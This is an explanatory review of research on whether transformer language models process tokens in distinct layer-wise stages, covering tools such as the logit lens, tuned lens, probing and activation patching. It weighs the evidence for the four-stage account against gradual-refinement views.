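# Stages of inference in transformer language models: the proposed accounts and the evidence for them

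## How a token passes through a transformer, and what a claim about stages asserts

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on models of this kind. The text passes through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model family from 2019 that much of this research uses, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The layers have different learned weights but the same form, so there is no division of work between them by design. Training may still produce one. Researchers who have looked for such a division have proposed four successive stages, gradual refinement without stages, two halves (one building features, one refining the output), three phases set by a few very large activations, and an abstract middle between input and output. A stage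 in these accounts is a contiguous range of layers that is supposed to do one kind of work.

### From text to next-token distribution

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens ("Eiffel" may come out as several pieces). For each token the model looks up a vector in its embedding matrix and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, this vector has 1,600 entries. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each position and that every layer adds to:

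$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream at one position as it enters layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of the layer's attention, and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). In GPT-2, the MLP works on the stream after attention has added to it, so $m_l$ is a function of $h_l + a_l$. In Pythia, an open model family built for research, attention and the MLP both work on $h_l$ in parallel. These formulas leave out normalisation, which rescales the input to each part.

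Only attention carries information from one position to another. An attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a single head adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over the current and earlier positions and determine which positions the head takes information from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head takes and the form in which it delivers it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that where a head takes information from is separable from what it takes and delivers, so one can study a head's attention pattern apart from the content the head moves.

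The MLP transforms each position's vector separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $x$ is its input and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of the intermediate vector $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one neuron. At the position of "in", the MLP uses only that position's vector, which includes any information attention has already moved there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

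After the last of $L$ layers, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Elhage and colleagues worked through the case of a model with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds. Such a model can at best approximate how often one token follows another. After "in", it would rank the words that usually follow "in", whatever came before. So everything that makes "Paris" likelier than "London" has to come from what the layers add, and anything about the tower has to reach the last position through attention. The position of "Tower" has its own vector. Attention heads at later positions draw on this vector as it passes through the layers, and it ends in a prediction of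 what follows "Tower". Because the vector serves both purposes, it complicates any measure that averages over positions.

Summing the updates over all layers gives $h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l + m_l)$, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing of its own. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Layer 20 can therefore use the output of layer 2 directly and ignore the output of layer 19. Experiments are needed to show that a layer depends on an earlier layer's output, since the order of the layers doesn't establish it.

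### The measuring tools

Two quantities describe distributions over the vocabulary. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens it can reach 15.6 bits. Entropy observes how confident a prediction is, says nothing about whether it is right, and involves no intervention. KL divergence compares two distributions:

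$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose a model's final output gives "Paris" 0.8 and "France" 0.2, while a reading from a middle layer gives 0.4 and 0.6. The entropies are 0.72 and 0.97 bits, and the KL divergence of the middle reading from the final output is 0.48 bits. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.55 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is also only an observational measure. Studies of stages use it to compare an intermediate reading with the final output and to compare a damaged model with the intact one, so readers need to check which two distributions a graph compares.

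To get an intermediate reading at all, one needs a way to turn a middle layer's vector into a distribution. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own last step early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a middle layer's vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that this amounts to setting the additions of all remaining layers to zero. The lens shows which tokens the vector would favour if the model stopped there, without changing the model's computation. It can mislead, because a middle layer may not store information in the format that the unembedding can decode. Belrose and colleagues found cases in the BLOOM and OPT model families where the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the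 layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was systematically biased towards some tokens, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the bias between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output. The tuned lens measures how much of the final prediction can be recovered from a layer, again without intervening. Across the models in the study, it had much lower bias and much better predictions than the logit lens. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a lens fitted to the final output may produce predictions that resemble that output and miss the intermediate steps.

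Both lenses are limited to the next token. For any other property, researchers train a linear probe, a small classifier $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$, on labelled examples, such as vectors from texts about landmarks, each labelled with the landmark's country. A probe tests whether a property is linearly readable from a layer, without intervening on the model. High accuracy can mean that the vector carries the property, or that the probe relies on something correlated with it. One check is a control task with random labels. If the probe learns those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the vector carries the property. Even a sound probe does not show whether any later layer uses the information it reads.

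The remaining tools change the computation while it runs. Layer ablation removes a layer's contribution to test how much this damages the output. The simplest form, zero ablation, sets $h_{l+1} = h_l$. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used zero ablation and layer swaps, which run two neighbouring layers in reverse order. They measured the KL divergence from the intact model, the share of positions where the top token stayed the same, and the change in entropy.

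Ablation can overstate or understate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output with zero can overstate it. Zero is not a special value for the later layers, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, so some of the damage may come from giving those layers an input unlike anything in training. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset, is somewhat less prone to this problem. Ablation can understate importance when backup components compensate for the one removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backup made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution.

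Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For the running example it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in", but overwrite one chosen activation, such as an MLP output at one layer, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved, for instance by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
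4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Patching is an intervention that measures the effect of the difference between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a building's location, so parts of the model that handle only those shared features will not show up. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If a result needs both A and B, corrupting A alone destroys it, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone brings the result back. A more specific variant, path patching, lets the replaced activation affect only one chosen downstream component, to test whether that component depends on it directly.

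### Five claims in one

Accounts of stages usually join a description of what researchers measure to an interpretation of what the layers do. Lad and colleagues, for example, give each of their stages both a function and a set of "observable signatures". It is possible to be right about the signatures and wrong about the function, so it pays to separate what a stage account can assert:

1. Variation: some measure changes with depth.
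2. Boundary: the change happens at a particular layer or narrow band of layers, and not smoothly.
3. Function: the layers in the range do the job that the account names, and interventions show it.
4. Dependence: later ranges need what earlier ranges produce.
5. Generality: the division holds across tokens, tasks and models.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort questions about a model by the evidence each requires: what correlates with what, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence of a weaker kind is not enough to support a claim of a stronger kind. In their example, a probe that predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it.

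Suppose someone proposes a "recall stage" in the middle third of a model, where the model retrieves facts about whatever the text names. Observation alone can show variation across layers. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", one could use a tuned lens to follow the probability of "Paris" at the position of "in", or train probes on many landmarks to see at which layers the city becomes readable at the position of "Tower". A rising curve would be enough to show variation, but this is a weak claim, since a model that improved its guess a little at every layer would also produce a rising curve.

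Evidence for a boundary between stages has to show how a measurement changes from layer to layer on individual prompts, because averaging can hide sudden changes. If "Paris" appears suddenly at layer 14 on one prompt and the answer to another appears suddenly at layer 22, the average over many prompts will look like a gentle slope. A sudden change can also mislead, since it may be an artifact of the measurement. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by the statistics of their vectors and found an abrupt change at layer 4, but two outlier dimensions caused it. With those dimensions removed, the statistics changed smoothly across layers. A boundary is more believable when different kinds of measurement place it at the same layer.

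Determining what a part of the model does requires intervening on it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this for prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored individual activations from the run without noise. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 (a relative depth of about 31 percent) recovered 8.7 points. This shows that the needed information was present by layer 15, but not which components supplied it, because the restored stream includes the contributions of every earlier layer. Identifying those components requires restoring their outputs separately.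 At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

The recall stage would need similar evidence for "Paris", and evidence that removing these layers harms the recall of cities more than it harms other abilities, such as grammar, and more than removing an equal number of layers elsewhere does. Even then, a patching result can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching a single direction within an activation can change the output as intended although the model does not use that direction for the concept. The direction may combine one part that differs between the prompts but affects nothing downstream with an unrelated part that does affect the output. The name given to the layers' job may also be too broad, because what they do looks narrower than storing a fact. One can edit a model so that it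 places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even advises flying to Rome to see it, but according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the edited model still does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower".

Dependence concerns the links between ranges. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) gives a good example of the evidence, using experiments that interfere with attention between chosen positions. On its account, early MLPs first add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then reaches the last position, and finally attention heads extract the right attribute from the enriched subject vector. For our prompt, this account predicts that the model should fail to produce "Paris" if we either cut the later layers' attention from "in"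 back to "Tower" or supply those layers with an unenriched vector for "Tower".

Some late components do not fit that chain. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that promote answers suited to the relation, such as names of cities after "is in", but barely depend on the subject. Patching the top few of them did not reduce performance on average. Such a head could come after the recall stage and promote "Paris" without using anything that stage produced.

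Generality is the hardest of the five to establish. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts tested. To generalize from an experiment on landmarks, one would have to find the same recall stage for people and chemical elements, and check what those layers do at a comma or in a line of code that names nothing. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 48-layer one also requires relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total, which assumes that stages lengthen in proportion as models get deeper. Even a pattern that holds on average over a large sample of text can fail for most individual tokens. Lad and colleagues, who measured a million tokens in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, caution that their stages are aggregate patterns with fuzzy boundaries, and that any particular kind of token may follow a different course.

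## The four-stage account

Lad and colleagues proposed the four stages in 2024, after the layer deletions and swaps mentioned above showed that language models still work surprisingly well with missing or misplaced layers. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), added models and experiments and revised the claims.

Under the four-stage account, a model processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" roughly as follows. The first layers join the pieces of "Eiffel" and connect them with "Tower", so that the vector at "Tower" represents the specific monument. The next layers add features of the monument, such as its country. Around the middle of the model, the layers start to turn these features into candidates for the next token, perhaps "Paris", "France" and "the". The last layers remove information that no longer helps predict the next token and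 set the final probabilities of the candidates.

| Stage | Approximate place | Proposed work | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion or swapping; much attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of the context and of the things it mentions | Probes improve while the next-token prediction hardly does |
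| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Convert features into plausible next tokens, using many components at once | Prediction neurons multiply; the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Suppress irrelevant features and finalise the distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs are large |

### Deleting and swapping layers

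The researchers ran a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through each model once for every layer they deleted. They did the same for every pair of neighbours they swapped. To see how the two interventions differ, write $f_l(h)$ for everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream when its input is $h$. After layers $l$ and $l+1$, the stream is then:

$$\text{intact:}\quad h + f_l(h) + f_{l+1}\big(h + f_l(h)\big)$$

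$$\text{layer } l \text{ deleted:}\quad h + f_{l+1}(h)$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad h + f_{l+1}(h) + f_l\big(h + f_{l+1}(h)\big)$$

Deleting a layer removes its contribution and changes the next layer's input. Swapping two adjacent layers keeps both contributions and changes only the inputs they are computed from. If neither layer relies much on the other's output, the residual stream after the swap will be close to that of the intact model.

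Without any retraining, the GPT-2 and Pythia models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at picking the next token after a layer was deleted or swapped with its neighbor. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second was catastrophic. Changing the final layers also did more damage than changing the middle ones, and swaps did less damage than deletions. Lad and colleagues repeated the test on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). On these, interventions at the first and last layers ruined performance, while interventions on the layers in between did little damage.

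The 2024 version also reported that models with more layers were more robust. This is partly because one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. It is 8 percent of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2 percent in GPT-2 XL. A fairer comparison would delete the same share of layers from each model.

These interventions are the most direct in the study, and they show that layers at different depths aren't interchangeable. But the damage curve is high at both ends and low in between, so it separates at most three regions. It gives no reason to split the robust middle into feature engineering and prediction ensembling, so evidence for that boundary has to come from other measurements. The damage also doesn't show what a layer was doing. Zero-ablating the first layer, for example, could ruin the output whatever that layer does, because later layers receive unfamiliar input.

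Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are so robust because residual connections let a model learn many shallow paths that contribute to the same output, so it can do without any one of them. There are other possible explanations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions.

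### Detokenization

The first stage, detokenization, is supposed to undo the tokenizer's splitting of words. Before a model can use facts about the Eiffel Tower, it has to put "Eiffel" back together, and in this account that happens in the early layers.

If early layers join the pieces of split words, their attention should favour nearby tokens, since those pieces are next to each other. Lad and colleagues measured how much attention goes to nearby tokens at each depth and found that it was higher in early layers than in later ones. They also point to "subjoiner" heads, which are attention heads that join the pieces of a split word.

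The local attention fits the account, but it also fits others, because an attention pattern doesn't show what information the head moves. A head that attends to the previous token may be joining "Eif" to "fel". It may also be recording which word came before, which helps with grammar and with continuing repeated phrases but doesn't involve assembling words.

The severe damage from deleting the first layer is also ambiguous. If this layer mattered mainly because it joins pieces of words, deleting it should do far more harm after a split word than after a common word that is a single token. The reported damage is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show whether the harm differs in this way.

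### Feature engineering

Layers in the second stage should add information about the text to the vectors but bring the model hardly any closer to its prediction.

To test the first half of this, the researchers used Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "she sat on the bank of the river" and "the bank raised its fees". At each layer, they measured how accurately the similarity of the model's vectors predicted the answer. In all five model families, accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then declined.

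The rise is small. Accuracy stayed between roughly 52 and 64 percent, while guessing gives 50. The vectors in the middle separate word senses better than those at either end, but still not well. Word sense is also only one feature, and for others Lad and colleagues rely on earlier work, including experiments by Meng and colleagues on factual recall.

The other half of the signature comes from the logit lens. Through the early and middle layers, the distributions it produces have high entropy, and their KL divergence from the final output is also high. Both fall mainly in the second half of the model. (The revised text describes the divergence as low in the early layers, but the paper's own plots show the opposite.)

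Together, the two curves are the account's best argument against the idea that a model simply improves its guess at every layer. According to this argument, the middle layers accumulate useful information that isn't yet a prediction. But the argument's strength depends on the lens, because the logit lens would show high entropy and high divergence even if the middle layers held a rough prediction in a format that the unembedding can't decode. The tuned lens gets better results, which suggests that at least some of the apparent lack of progress comes from the logit lens itself.

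### The change near the middle

The most specific evidence for a boundary between the second and third stages comes from a closer look at the swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. The two have similar parameter counts, but GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers. Lad and colleagues recorded what the attention part and the MLP of each layer add to the stream, with and without the swap, and compared these outputs by cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They calculated three values:

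- Self-similarity compares a layer's output after the swap with its own output in the normal model. It is high if the layer does the same thing wherever it is.
- Index similarity compares the moved layer's output with that of the layer whose place it took. It is high if the layer adapts to its new place.
- Adjacent similarity compares neighbouring layers in the normal model, as a baseline.

Self-similarity was high throughout, but in the first half the MLPs' index similarity was even higher. When one of these MLPs ran one place early, its output was closer to what its predecessor would have added than to its own usual output. This would be expected if neighbouring MLPs contribute to the same computation and each does whatever part of it remains, and Lad and colleagues take it as evidence that the second stage refines features iteratively.

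About halfway through both models, index similarity dropped sharply and the MLPs' outputs became nearly orthogonal to those of their neighbours, while self-similarity stayed high. From there on, each MLP seems to perform its own function regardless of position. The researchers interpret this change as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling.

This is a good kind of evidence for a boundary, because it comes from an intervention and doesn't depend on the logit lens. But it is limited to two models, and the trends were smoother in GPT-2 XL than in Pythia. In the second half of the layers, Pythia's attention heads became closer to orthogonal, while GPT-2's became more alike and more redundant. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 refines its output more gradually because it has more layers. That may be right, but then what happens at the halfway point would depend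 partly on the model's depth.

### Prediction ensembling

In the third stage, many components are supposed to add up to a prediction. Of these components, the researchers studied individual MLP neurons, which they classified from the model's weights alone, using a method that Gurnee and others had earlier applied to GPT-2.

When neuron $i$ has activation $\sigma_i$, it adds $\sigma_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is its column of the MLP's output matrix. Leaving aside the final normalisation and any reaction by later layers, the effect on the token scores is $\sigma_i$ times the vector

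$$e = W_U w_i,$$

which has one entry per vocabulary token. Most neurons affect the scores diffusely, so their entries form something like a bell curve. A neuron that is about particular tokens has a few extreme entries and leaves the rest close to zero. Two statistics pick out such neurons:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(e) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\left(\frac{e_v-\mu}{s}\right)^4, \qquad \mathrm{skew}(e) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\left(\frac{e_v-\mu}{s}\right)^3$$

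Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are extreme, and skew is positive when those entries lie above the rest and negative when they lie below. A neuron with high kurtosis counts as a prediction neuron if its skew is positive and as a suppression neuron if its skew is negative.

If a neuron's vector has a 1 for 100 of 50,000 tokens and a 0 for the rest, its kurtosis is about 498 and its skew about 22, compared with 3 and 0 for a normal distribution. If the 100 entries are −1 instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is about −22. A neuron that raises one set of 100 tokens and lowers another 100 equally has a kurtosis of 250 and no skew, so it is neither kind, even though it affects the prediction.

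The method takes little compute and needs no text, but weights alone don't show how often a neuron is active or whether later layers cancel its effect. The labels also depend on activations being positive. This is nearly true of GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, whose activation function hardly goes below zero. In Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, the MLP multiplies two signals and the product can be strongly negative, so a "prediction neuron" may lower the probability of tokens it is labeled as raising.

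Prediction neurons are rare in the first half of the models. Their density then rises, peaks at about 85 percent of depth and declines over the last tenth. Lad and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the logit lens output and the final output falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common. They see the same relation between models, as Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than later Phi models and its divergence falls less steeply. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15 percent of a layer's neurons are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons. These densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia.

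Not all of those ratios support the account. They imply that GPT-2 generally has a lower density of such neurons than Pythia, but the researchers report a steeper and smoother fall in divergence for GPT-2. The density of neurons therefore explains the slope better within the Phi family than across families. Nobody removed the neurons in this comparison, so the match between the two curves is a correlation. That correlation is fairly natural, because neurons that write directly to the token scores tend to be where the scores form.

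To examine the "ensembling" part of the name, the researchers studied one small prediction in GPT-2 XL, whether the last of 24 tokens ends in "-ing". They chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons associated with "-ing" tokens and recorded their activations one token earlier, where the model has to predict the last token. They then trained linear probes on each neuron separately and on groups of the best ones, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

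The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. Groups should do better if the prediction is spread over many neurons that each hold part of the evidence. This explanation is more plausible because the model, like a linear probe, adds up the neurons' contributions.

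Still, it is less impressive than it sounds that the probe beat the model. Combining several informative signals nearly always improves a classifier, and the probe had labels for this exact question, while the model has to assign probabilities across the whole vocabulary. To tie the result to the third stage, one would want to run the same test on groups of neurons from the middle layers, and to ablate the group to see whether the model's own "-ing" predictions get worse. The strength of single suppression neurons also fits a little awkwardly with the account, which gives suppression its own stage at the end.

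### Residual sharpening

In the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become less common, but the logit lens distribution continues to approach the final output, in some models faster than before. Some other mechanism must be at work, and Lad and colleagues propose suppression. The number of suppression neurons rises sharply near the end in every model they examined and overtakes that of prediction neurons, while the entropy of the lens distribution generally falls. They suggest that suppression neurons remove obsolete features, lower the scores of improbable tokens and adjust the model's confidence.

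If late layers sharpen the output distribution, running them twice should sharpen it further. To test this, the researchers duplicated each layer in a block of five neighbouring layers, so that a block starting at layer 5 runs in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final output compared with the unchanged model, and lowered it more than repeating earlier blocks did. The researchers also tried blocks of three. When the repeated layers were at about 80 to 90 percent of the model's depth, benchmark performance also improved, which the paper illustrates with Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag.

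The benchmark gains matter because lower entropy alone could mean that the model had become overconfident. But the experiment doesn't separate the last two stages. Entropy fell for blocks throughout the second half, and most of that half belongs to prediction ensembling. Any layer that pushes the stream towards the favoured tokens will push it further if it runs twice, whether it raises those tokens' scores or lowers the scores of other tokens. A more direct test of the proposed mechanism would be to remove only the suppression neurons and check whether entropy rises.

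The remaining signature is the size of the MLP outputs, which grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 16 models of the revised study. The researchers read a larger output as a larger contribution to the stream. Whether it is larger depends on the size of the stream, because the model normalises the final vector before the unembedding. If the output and the stream both double in size, the output has no more influence than before.

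### What the experiments can support

The evidence is uneven across the five claims that a stage account can make.

| Claim | Evidence | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Damage from deletions and swaps; local attention; Word-in-Context accuracy; lens entropy and KL divergence; neuron densities; MLP output size | Little more; each measure changes with depth |
| Boundary | Similarities of swapped layers change about halfway; suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons near the end | Sudden changes on individual prompts, at the same layer for several measures |
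| Function | Repeated late layers lower entropy; "-ing" probes, more weakly | Interventions that impair the named job and spare others |
| Dependence | Deleting the first layer disrupts the rest of the model | Moving or removing whole stages |
| Generality | 16 models in five families; three benchmarks | Results for separate kinds of token and text |

The account depends most on the claim that each stage does a particular job, since the stages are named after those jobs. If so, removing the feature-engineering layers, for example, should reduce the model's ability to tell word senses apart more than its other abilities. The study intervenes on whole layers but only observes neurons, heads and features. Connecting the two kinds of evidence would require intervening on the neurons, heads and features too.

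There is even less evidence that each stage depends on the one before it. The word "stage" implies such an order, in which ensembling requires features and features require whole words. Swapping two neighbouring layers moves each by one place, or 2 percent of the depth of GPT-2 XL, which is too little to take most layers out of their stage. The small effect of swaps in the middle suggests, if anything, that the exact order of layers within a stage isn't very important. Testing the order of the stages would require running a block of ensembling layers before a block of feature-engineering layers, and comparing the damage with that from an equally large rearrangement inside one stage.

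The study is broader than most, covering models from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and architectures that differ in how attention and MLPs connect. Lad and colleagues warn that the stage boundaries are approximate and the trends are averages. They also allow that several stages may take place within a single layer, and they don't explain why models differ. Allowing stages to share a layer makes the account more plausible but also harder to test. If a layer can assemble words at one position and sharpen a prediction at another, a stage is only a range of layers in which one kind of work is more common than elsewhere.

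### How the account changed

The 2024 version proposed "four universal stages of inference" on the basis of eight models. The revision doubled that number and included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which did not exist when the first version appeared. It also added a Word-in-Context probe, benchmark tests and experiments that repeated layers, all run by Lee. The claim also became more modest. The abstract no longer uses the word "universal" and now describes stages "observed across diverse model families and sizes". The proposal was still called a "framework" for a while, but the final abstract calls it a "hypothesis".

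The boundaries between stages also became more gradual in the revision. In the first abstract, the second half of the model "begins with a phase transition", after which the vectors align more with the vocabulary, and sharpening happens in the last layer. The final abstract doesn't mention a phase transition, and the revised analysis spreads the fourth stage over the last several layers. This fits the data better, since most of the measured curves bend gradually.

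The first version of the paper listed attention-heavy computation as a signature of feature engineering, while the revision lists it under detokenization. The revision makes more sense, because a stage that combines neighbouring tokens needs attention. But if the signature could fit either stage, it doesn't help much in telling them apart. The change also suggests that the researchers chose the stages first and then matched the observations to them, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but only weakly confirms it.

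Finally, "residual sharpening" became "residual calibration". Sharpening implies that the model becomes more confident, while calibration also covers cases in which it should become less confident. Joshi et al. (2025) report something similar in models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. In a phase in the later layers, the models adjust their confidence after the choice of answer is already certain. Joshi et al. use "calibration" to mean that confidence matches accuracy. If the fourth stage does calibrate in that sense, falling entropy is not enough to identify it, and researchers have to check at each layer how often the model is right when it is confident.

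## Gradual refinement without stages

In the four-stage account, the middle layers build features while the prediction hardly changes. In a rival view, called iterative inference, the residual stream carries a prediction of the next token from early on, and every layer adjusts it slightly. If this view is right, the layers all do the same kind of work but differ in how good the prediction is when it reaches them.

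### From image classifiers to language models

The idea comes from residual networks, a type of image classifier whose blocks, like transformer layers, add their outputs to a running vector. These networks often work well with a block missing, which led some researchers to suspect that successive blocks improve one representation instead of building new ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave this suspicion a precise form. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier to the vector $h$. If each block adds only a small amount $F_j(h_j)$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

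$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left side, and it can do so by making the products in the sum negative. Each block then moves the vector against the gradient, like a small step of gradient descent during inference.

In classifiers trained on small photographs, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was indeed negative for every block, most strongly for the higher ones. But the expansion holds only for small changes, and in two of the four architectures the first blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length. Removing those blocks also sharply reduced accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues, whose paper formalised gradual refinement, concluded that lower blocks mainly learn representations and higher blocks refine them.

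Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, and at every layer the cosine was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05. This is far more than chance would produce, since only one in twenty pairs of random vectors of this dimension has a cosine below −0.0006. But a cosine of 0.05 means only 0.25 percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99.75 percent could build features or prepare information for other positions. Useful layers of any kind should also produce a slightly negative cosine, because a layer that helps the model tends to lower the loss.

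The idea reached language models through nostalgebraist's (2020) blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens and applied it to the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. The earliest readings were sometimes nonsense. Later ones were shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses, often with a "pretty good guess" somewhere in the middle. For example, the top guess after "an aut" was "oreceptor" at an early layer and eventually became "oregressive".

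The post also offers a reason for small steps. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In a simplified case, one layer that makes a change of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten layers that each make a tenth of the change have a total penalty of $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. Spreading a computation over many layers therefore reduces the penalty.

But one of the post's examples doesn't look gradual. In a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the word ranks low until the very last layers. nostalgebraist cautions that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain, so they may have encoded the word in some other form.

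*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) explains how an MLP could make small changes to the prediction. Apart from normalisation, a neuron that adds $\sigma_i e_v$ to the score of token $v$ multiplies the token's probability by $\exp(\sigma_i e_v)$, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Graduate students examined the 30 tokens most promoted by each neuron in a sample. In GPT-2, 37 percent of these tokens belonged to a recognisable group, such as drinks or relative pronouns, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. Such groups appeared at every depth.

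The researchers then looked at the ten strongest neurons in each MLP of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the token that the model finally predicted took the lead for good, the largest push in its favour averaged 8.5 and the largest push against it averaged 4.9. When a leading token lost its place, the two were nearly equal, at 4.0 and 3.6. Leading tokens thus seem to lose their place because others overtake them, not because neurons push them down. In the last two layers, however, neurons push strongly against the leading token, which fits the late suppression that Lad and colleagues describe.

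Geva and colleagues also switched on ten neurons that promote harmless words, which cut the share of toxic continuations from 58.5 to 30.8 percent but made the text somewhat less fluent. This shows that the neurons can influence the output, but not that the model normally reaches its predictions this way. The study also leaves out attention.

The tuned lens made the gradual view more convincing, because its predictions improve with each layer even in models where the logit lens fails. A correction trained for one layer also works nearly as well on neighbouring layers, so the format of the vectors changes slowly. But later layers can also make predictions worse. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts containing wrongly answered examples, predictions read from an intermediate layer were more accurate than the final output, which fell to chance.

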